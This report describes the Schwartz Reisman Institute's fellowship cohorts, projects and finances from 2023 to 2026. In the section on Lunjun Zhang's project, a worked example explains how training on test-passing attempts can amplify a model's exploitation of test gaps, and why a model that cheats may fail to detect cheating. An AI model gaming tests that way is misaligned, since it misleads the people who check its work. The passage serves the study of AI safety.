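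A language model may give the right answer only because the story appears many times in its training data. A better test changes a detail that matters. If Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the marble, the right answer becomes the box, and a model that has only memorized the story will get it wrong. Even a model that passes many such variations may reach its answers differently from a person, which is presumably why Gelpí wanted to examine internal representations as well as answers. SRI doesn't present the benchmark as a safety project, but it is relevant to safety because a model that understands what people believe is better able to help or deceive them.

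Jessica Bo, also a 2024 fellow, tested how explanations and other transparency tools could help people judge what a model can do, so that they rely on it only when it is right. Joshua Brecka, in philosophy, planned to define trustworthy AI by how far a system deserves to become part of a person's thinking.

### Algorithms in public services

Shion Guha, a professor of information appointed in 2023, studies how public agencies design, use and evaluate algorithms in areas such as child welfare and criminal justice. Guha's approach, human-centred data science, combines computational and interpretive methods with attention to the people who use an algorithm or are subject to it.

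Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how an algorithm will affect families. Suppose a child welfare agency uses one to screen 1,000 families, and children are in serious danger in 20 of them. The algorithm correctly flags 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, which is 98 families. Only 14% of the 114 flagged families then have children in serious danger. The effect on families depends mostly on how caseworkers respond to a flag. A caseworker who treats it as a reason to make a phone call will do much less harm to the 98 wrongly flagged families than one who treats it as a finding. The agency's records may also mislead anyone checking the algorithm, because they contain only the cases of harm that somebody found.

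Kelly McConvey, a doctoral student in the same faculty and a fellow that year, examined algorithmic decisions and surveillance in higher education, including how institutions collect, share and base decisions on data about students' learning. Guha and McConvey had written a paper together before their fellowships, and McConvey was due to present it at an SRI workshop in June 2023. Erina Moon continued this line of research in 2024 with a project on AI tools for staff who serve homeless people. Moon planned to ask service providers in Toronto for their views and to examine whether the tools could reduce structural inequalities.

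Guha also joined Laura Rosella and Jennifer Gibson in a network for predicting and preventing diabetes with AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) reported that the network received $900,000 from CIFAR, a Canadian research funder. The grant is 36 times the size of a faculty fellowship. SRI's summary does not connect it to Guha's fellowship project.

### Health care guardrails and border technology

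Zubin Austin, a professor of pharmacy, had the most direct AI governance project of the eight professors. "Regulatory Guardrails for Adoption and Implementation of AI Technologies in Health Care" ran from July 2024 to June 2026. Austin planned to study AI from the perspective of regulators of health professionals and ask what safeguards they need as some work moves to systems that act without a human "in the loop".

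Professional regulators license people, and they can investigate or suspend a pharmacist who approves a dangerous prescription. If software recommends the drug and the pharmacist approves it, the pharmacist is still answerable, at least on paper. If the software issues the prescription itself, there may be no licensed person whose judgment the regulator can examine. Requiring a human signature on everything would preserve accountability but lose much of the time saved, and people who approve hundreds of mostly correct recommendations tend to stop checking them.

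Jamie Duncan, a doctoral student in criminology and a 2023 fellow, studied how governments come to adopt new border security technology. Duncan combined computational and qualitative methods to trace the influence of state officials, the companies that sell the systems, and advocacy organizations. The decision to adopt a system can matter more than later rules, because an agency that has bought a system and trained its staff on it has a strong reason to keep using it.

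### Industrial robots and a voting chatbot

Felix Cheung, a psychologist, planned what SRI called the first large-scale global study of how industrial robots affect well-being, with data from one million people in 67 countries. The study was to test whether automation brings a net benefit and whether some groups gain less than others. The sample averages about 15,000 people per country, which is enough to compare groups within countries. It helps less with the question of net benefit if the study measures robot use by country, because everyone in a country would then have the same exposure and the comparison would be closer to one of 67 cases than of one million. Countries with many robots also tend to be rich, which affects well-being in other ways, so Cheung would need to follow changes over time or find another way to separate the effects of robots from those of wealth.

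Semra Sevi, a political scientist, proposed to train a chatbot on party platforms and test it on young people who don't identify with any party. Ordinary voting-advice websites ask everyone the same questions and name the party that matches best, whereas a chatbot lets people ask about whatever concerns them. Sevi planned to measure whether using the chatbot helped participants embrace a party and made them more likely to vote. A chatbot could have both effects by describing a party in attractive but inaccurate terms, so its accuracy needs a separate test.

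Both fellowships ended in June 2026. The other faculty fellows from these years were Daniela Galatro, who combined machine learning with Indigenous approaches to study contaminants in Fort William First Nation; Avery Slater, who was writing a book on poetry and computation; and Kristina McElheran, who studied whether suggestions from language models could make hiring more inclusive.

### How many projects concerned safety or governance

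Of the 39 fellows appointed in 2023 and 2024, two had clear AI safety projects (Pitis and Michael Zhang) and four had AI governance projects (Guha, McConvey, Duncan and Austin). Including Duncan is debatable because the project description refers to new technologies, not specifically to AI.

A looser count of safety projects would also include those of Unnikrishnan, Gelpí, Bo, Brecka and Siyi Wu. Wu wanted to design explainable AI for climate science in line with human values. A looser count of governance projects would add Moon's project, Michael Beauvais's research on privacy law for young people, and Madison Mackley's research on how Canadian public bodies govern data. Even with these included, 25 of the 39 projects were on other subjects, such as green roofs, vascular surgery and robots that help older people keep their cognitive skills.

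### Later careers

Several of the students now work at other universities. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Our Community* lists Pitis at the University of Michigan, with interests that include AI alignment and combining preferences. Gelpí is at Johns Hopkins University, in the same school as SRI's first director, Gillian Hadfield, and Duncan is at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus. Beauvais went to the European University Institute, Rifat to Notre Dame, Ferguson to Waterloo and Wenxi Liao to Guelph. Alice Huang, who used computer models to study how groups form beliefs, went to Western University. Of the eight professors appointed in 2023 and 2024, Slater is now an SRI research lead and the other seven are faculty affiliates.

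This is a good record, but a list of SRI's community includes only people who stayed connected to it. The list can't show what share of all fellows found academic jobs, or whether $7,500 and a year of weekly meetings made a difference to those who did.

### Checking the 2024 totals

The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) said when it announced the 2024 cohort that more than 100 University of Toronto scholars had received its fellowships and that it had awarded more than $1 million. The table uses the award amounts in the published calls. The 2020 awards are assumed to be the same size because SRI didn't announce their value. For 2022, the table gives the number of places offered.

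| Year | Faculty fellows | Graduate fellows | Value of awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 15 | $212,500 |
| 2021 | 4 | 15 | $212,500 |
| 2022 | up to 4 | up to 15 | up to $212,500 |
| 2023 | 4 | 16 | $220,000 |
| 2024 | 4 | 15 | $212,500 |
| Total | up to 20 | up to 76 | up to $1,070,000 |

The $1 million total makes sense if SRI filled most of its places in 2022. With 15 students and no professors that year, the total would have been $970,000, so SRI probably appointed at least two professors or several more students. The total also includes money that the 2024 fellows had not yet received.

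A total of more than 100 people is harder to reconcile with the table, which allows for at most 96 awards. Lillio Mok and Reid McIlroy-Young each received two, which leaves at most 94 people, or 93 if Harish was also appointed twice. SRI advertised for 19 new fellows in 2022 and would have had to appoint at least seven more to pass 100. Its count may instead include people with other awards, such as its postdoctoral or teaching fellowships.

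## Graduate fellowships and new appointments, 2025 to 2026

SRI's 2025 and 2026 fellowship calls were open only to graduate students, and each led to a cohort of 15. SRI last appointed faculty fellows in 2024, when it chose four professors.

### Faculty fellowships after 2024

SRI appears to have issued no faculty call since then. In June 2026 it announced on its *Get Involved* page that the next graduate call would open in November, but it listed no fellowship for the university's professors. The graduate section still has a leftover sentence saying that "faculty fellow applicants" may be at any stage of their career. By November 2026 the institute's directory had no heading for faculty fellows. SRI doesn't give a reason on either page, or say whether the faculty fellowship has ended or only paused.

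Without new faculty fellows, SRI commits only a little over half as much money to new awards each year as it did with them, and all of it goes to students. Professors can still become affiliates, and SRI appointed 24 new affiliates for 2025–26, its largest intake so far. Affiliates get seminars, research exchanges and publicity for their work, but none of this pays for a research assistant, so affiliation doesn't replace the faculty fellowship.

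### The 2025–26 fellows

SRI announced the 2025–26 cohort on June 9, 2025. Computer science had five of the 15 places, the Faculty of Information had four, and electrical and computer engineering had two. The other four fellows came from applied psychology, criminology, health policy, and the history and philosophy of science.

Three of the projects deal with technical problems in controlling or testing AI systems. The Schwartz Reisman Institute described each in two or three sentences when the fellowships began, so the examples below illustrate the problems rather than the fellows' methods.

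**Lunjun Zhang**, in computer science, works on AI alignment and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps produce a better version of itself, and that version then does the same. Zhang is particularly interested in how language models can get better at acting as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, without losing their alignment with human values.

One simple form of self-improvement is for a model to attempt a task many times and train on the attempts that pass a check. Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts at a programming task solve it properly, 10% exploit a gap in the tests, and 60% fail. The first two groups both pass the tests. If the model learned to imitate its passing attempts exactly, 75% of its new attempts would be proper solutions and 25% would be cheats. The pass rate would rise from 40% to 100%, which would look like pure progress even though cheating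 had risen from 10% to 25%.

Harder tasks make this worse. If only 1% of attempts solve the task and 5% cheat, the same training produces a model that cheats five times out of six. People can improve the tests, but this gets harder as the model attempts tasks they can't easily check. They could use the model to check its own work, but a model that has learned to cheat may not be reliable at identifying cheating.

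**Kexin Li**, supervised by SRI director David Lie, works on machine unlearning for large language models. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes a "right to be forgotten", which lets people require an organization to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. But if a company has already trained a model on that data, deleting the original record doesn't undo its effect on the model's weights.

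Some calculations make it easy to remove one person's data. If 100 people have an average score of 50 and someone who scored 149 withdraws, the new average is (5,000 − 149)/99 = 49, as if that person had never taken part. A training example can't be subtracted from a neural network this way, because each example changes the weights and therefore the effect of every later example.

Ideally, the model could equally well have come from training without the deleted data. Let A be the training method, D the full data, F the data to forget and U the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F). It is approximate if the probability of any set of possible models differs between the two distributions by a factor of at most e^ε.

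This is close to the definition of differential privacy that Aleksandar Nikolov worked with in the first cohort. If developers train a model with differential privacy, it already passes the approximate test for any one person without any unlearning. The guarantee weakens as requests accumulate, because the factor for k people is e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 for one person but about 22,000 for 100 people.

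Retraining from scratch gives exact unlearning but takes far too much computation to repeat for every request. Another option that takes less computation is to divide the data into ten parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their predictions by vote. One request then requires retraining only one model. But ten requests landing at random would affect six or seven of the models on average, and each model is trained on only a tenth of the data.

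Another option is to train the finished model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted information. This may only hide the information, which a differently worded question could still bring out. It may also make the model worse on related topics. A medical model that no longer reveals a patient's data should still be able to answer questions about the patient's disease, which is presumably why Li's project aims to preserve the model's functionality. To check the result properly, researchers would compare it with a model trained without the data, but making that model requires the retraining they wanted to avoid. The regulation doesn't specify how close the two models have to be.

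**Nanyu Luo**, in applied psychology, is developing a framework to evaluate artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities like a person's) on values such as fairness and empathy. The framework draws on psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and traits that can't be observed directly.

A standard psychometric model gives the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly as

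P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Suppose one AI system gets 73% on questions of difficulty 0, and another gets 50% on questions of difficulty 1. The formula gives both an ability of 1. AI benchmarks usually report only the percentage. Estimating the difficulties takes many test-takers, though, and there are far fewer AI systems than students. AI systems also often have similar training data, so their mistakes aren't independent.

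Values are harder to measure than ability because someone has to decide which answers count as fair or empathetic. A system may also have learned from its training text what a considerate answer looks like, much as a job applicant can guess which answers an employer wants on a personality test. So a good score on a fairness questionnaire matters only if it predicts behaviour elsewhere, such as whether the system treats two loan applicants alike when they differ only in name. If the answers change whenever a researcher rewords the questions, the system may have no stable trait to measure.

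### Other projects in the cohort

Kaushar Mahetaji's governance project examines how regional differences and dependence on infrastructure shape the development, use and regulation of open-source language models. A government can download such a model for free but still depend on foreign chips and data centres to run it.

Adebukola (Bukky) Shonibare, a doctoral student in criminology, is building Keepit, an AI tool for survivors of sexual violence to record what happened, learn about the relevant law and save evidence. SRI's announcement focuses on the tool. *Bukky Shonibare appointed graduate fellow of Schwartz Reisman Institute* (Doherty, 2025) reproduces Shonibare's own account, which is more cautious and describes research into whether, and under what conditions, AI can responsibly support evidence collection in Nigeria.

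Keepit is meant to use a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, to track who has handled the evidence. This could show a court that nobody had changed a recording since the survivor saved it, but not that the recording was accurate. A court might still reject the recording under its rules of evidence.

Several other fellows work on health care. Congyu (Emmy) Fang develops ways to train models on data from many sources while keeping the data confidential. Michael Cooper aims to make liver transplant waitlists fairer. David-Dan Nguyen compares algorithm-guided screening for prostate cancer with traditional screening, including cost and the risk of overdiagnosis. Rachel Katz, a philosopher, studies how AI tools will change the relationship between psychotherapists and patients. Outside health care, Mathew Iantorno studies retail automation, from automats to AI, with a focus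 on supermarkets.

### The 2026–27 fellows

The Schwartz Reisman Institute gives each current fellow's department and research interests in its directory. The table shows some of those interests.

| Fellow | Department or faculty | Interests include |
|---|---|---|
| Leif Anderson | Psychology | Empathy, empathic AI |
| Sara Bocchinfuso | Health policy | Surgical oncology, AI in evidence synthesis |
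| Marco Germanò | Law | AI alignment, institutional design |
| Md Arid Hasan | Computer science | Responsible AI, languages with little data |
| Sophia Jit | Computer science | Requirements engineering for AI, human-aligned AI |
| Dariia Kucheruk | Computer science | Health care AI, AI integration and governance |
| Patrick Yung Kang Lee | Computer science | Human–AI norms, AI ethics |
| Azhagu Meena | Information | Human-computer interaction |
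| Shawn Meikle | Industrial relations | Workplace safety, technology governance |
| Rowan O.A. Munson | Information | Design studies, participatory research |
| Gemma Postill | Health policy | Clinical decision support, AI governance |
| Benjamin Pulver | Art history | Cybernetics, AI slop |
| Frieda Rong | Computer science | Scenario-based testing, safety validation |
| Tracy Zhang | Pharmaceutical sciences | AI and risk, regulatory systems for AI |
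| Xingjian (Ken) Zhang | Management | Disclosures, trust |

Frieda Rong worked from 2024 to 2026 at Waabi, a self-driving vehicle company, on generating test scenarios from written descriptions. One of the papers Rong lists treats this as a constraint satisfaction problem. For example, a tester might ask for a cyclist to swerve in front of the car while a truck blocks the next lane. The software turns this into conditions on where each vehicle must be and when, then searches for movements that meet all of them. Engineers can then test dangerous situations that a car might not meet in years of driving on real roads, though only those that someone thinks to describe.

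Sophia Jit works on requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a system has to do. Requirements for AI systems are difficult to establish because no one can directly test a requirement like "be helpful", and people often find out what they wanted only after a system has done something else.

Marco Germanò's interests include alignment and the rule of law. Germanò's research covers cross-border regulation of emerging technologies, the role of law in governing open-source projects, and the Global South's influence on digital infrastructure (OFA Symposium, 2025). Germanò and Benedict Kingsbury gave a session at the symposium on how law should treat open data, software and AI models as the three converge. Tracy Zhang's interest in regulation overlaps with the fellowship project of Zubin Austin, a professor in Zhang's department.

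### Safety and governance in each cohort

In 2025–26, two graduate fellows had clear AI safety projects (Lunjun Zhang and Luo) and two had AI governance projects (Mahetaji and Li). Li's project could count as either, since it uses security research to meet a legal duty. A looser count would add Cooper's work on reliable and interpretable machine learning to the safety projects, and Shonibare's and Benjamin Cookson's work to the governance projects. Cookson, a student of Nisarg Shah, develops methods for fair collective decisions, with uses that include accountable AI systems.

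For 2026–27, the count has to use research interests instead of project descriptions. Rong and Jit are closest to safety, and Germanò, Tracy Zhang, Postill and Kucheruk are closest to governance. A looser count would also include Germanò under safety, for an interest in alignment, and Meikle under governance, for an interest in technology governance, for totals of three in safety and five in governance.

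| Graduate cohorts | Places | AI safety | AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 | 15 | 2 | 4 |

Together the two kinds made up 13% of graduate places in 2023 and 2024, 27% in 2025 and 40% in 2026. The 2026 figure is probably too high, because a fellow can list governance as an interest and spend the year on something else. The directory also contains mistakes. The interests it lists for Daniel Konikoff, a sociologist who studies policing, include deep learning and match those of the philosopher Travis LaCroix word for word.

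### The strategic plan and the projects

SRI's plan for 2025–2028 prioritizes safe AI systems, data integrity and social impacts. It also aims for more influence on policy and global leadership in AI governance. SRI chose the 2025–26 fellows before it released the plan, so only the 2026–27 cohort could reflect it.

That cohort matches the priorities only loosely. Two or three of the 15 fit the first priority. None lists privacy, security or data governance, the most obvious subjects under data integrity, although Fang and Li had worked on them the year before. Nearly everyone else fits under social impacts, a category broad enough for almost any study of technology. The call may have encouraged this, since the University of Toronto's *2026 Schwartz Reisman Institute Graduate Fellows* (2025) invites students whose work "explores the social impacts of technology" and doesn't mention safe AI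 in its summary.

### The research leads

The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) now depends more on its research leads for its safety work. It appointed eight for 2025–26, and the same eight were in its directory in November 2026. The leads are professors who help set the institute's direction, and four are former faculty fellows: Shah and Karina Vold from the first cohort, Anna Su from the second, and Avery Slater from 2023. The faculty fellowship can't supply more leads without new calls. SRI didn't state in its announcement what the leads receive.

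Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist and SRI's associate director, has the project most directly about safety, which concerns AI agents and the organizations that deploy them, especially small and medium-sized businesses. A developer can train an agent to avoid obvious harm but can't anticipate the rules of every trade and province. A dental clinic and a furniture shop might use the same agent to answer email, but only the clinic would need it to keep patients' records confidential. McIlraith plans to develop technical methods that let deployers add such rules and social norms themselves. CIFAR's AI safety program supports the project with a grant, and its researchers include Silviu Pitis, a 2023 graduate fellow.

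Shah is building two open-source software libraries. One condenses large sets of public statements into a summary, with provable guarantees that it is representative. For example, if 1,000 residents comment on a city plan, and 600 care about buses and 400 about parks, a summary of the five most popular statements might cover only buses. One possible guarantee is that for any 200 residents (a fifth of the total) who agree on a statement, the summary includes at least one statement that some of them support. The summary would then have to include a statement supported by some of the residents who care about parks. The other library helps developers apply definitions of fairness based on people's preferences.

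Su planned to study legal frameworks for AI agents and to convene a group on possible regulatory guidance for chatbots that offer therapy or legal help. In 2026 Su also began to set up the Rights & AI Network, which continues the subject of the fellowship. The network is a working group on how AI systems affect human rights frameworks, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute invited expressions of interest until September 17, 2026.

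The other leads' projects are mostly about AI's place in people's lives. Psychologist Michael Inzlicht studies AI companions and therapists, and Ashton Anderson is helping develop chatbots that cultivate virtues such as patience. Beth Coleman's working group on trust has already led to a white paper arguing that trust in AI is more than a technical problem.

### Visiting appointments

Bruce Schneier, a security expert and author, joined SRI and the university's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy as a visiting senior policy fellow for 2025–26. SRI's directory still listed Schneier in November 2026, so the appointment seems to have continued. Schneier's interests there include AI security and the future of democracy.

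Kaitlyn Regehr of University College London is SRI's first Global Fellow, for 2026–27. Under the terms SRI published in June 2026, Global Fellows are scholars from abroad who receive room, board and research support at Massey College, a college of the university. They must keep an academic post elsewhere and provide a letter confirming that they will return to it. Their main activities under the terms are seminars, monthly research events and the annual conference.

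The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Kaitlyn Regehr appointed as inaugural SRI Global Fellow* describes Regehr's role in RISE, a campaign that will work with universities around the world to teach the public how AI affects children and young people. The campaign follows a public health model and aims eventually to inform legislation. SRI credits Regehr's research with contributing to the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. The university also gave her a status-only professorship, which would not have qualified her for a faculty fellowship under the 2024 rules.

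### Former fellows who returned

Three former graduate fellows took up new roles at SRI in 2025. Sharon Ferguson and Konikoff became faculty affiliates, and Jessica Hall became a postdoctoral fellow.

Konikoff, now at the University of Alberta, has the closest connection to AI governance. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, his recent research is about how Canada governs police use of facial recognition. He previously ran the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's program on privacy, technology and surveillance, and led its advocacy on new AI and cybersecurity laws. Ferguson, at the University of Waterloo, still studies teams through their digital communications. Hall, a fellow in 2021–22, studied what it means to call a system "computational" and worked with Vold's research group. SRI's directory no longer listed Hall in November 2026.

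SRI's rules require faculty affiliates to hold a post at the University of Toronto, but four of the eight new affiliates, Ferguson, Konikoff, LaCroix and Atrisha Sarkar, work elsewhere. All four previously held posts at SRI, LaCroix and Sarkar as postdoctoral fellows. The other four had no earlier SRI post, and all work at the university. In practice, SRI seems to waive the rule for its alumni. Its affiliates also include the former graduate fellows Noam Kolt at the Hebrew University, Elliot Creager at Waterloo, Evi Micha at the University of Southern California and Julian Posada at Yale.

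Of the 15 fellows from 2025–26, 11 were listed as graduate affiliates by November 2026. The other four, Cooper, Iantorno, Suhyeon Yoo and Lunjun Zhang, were already PhD candidates when their fellowships began, so some may have graduated.
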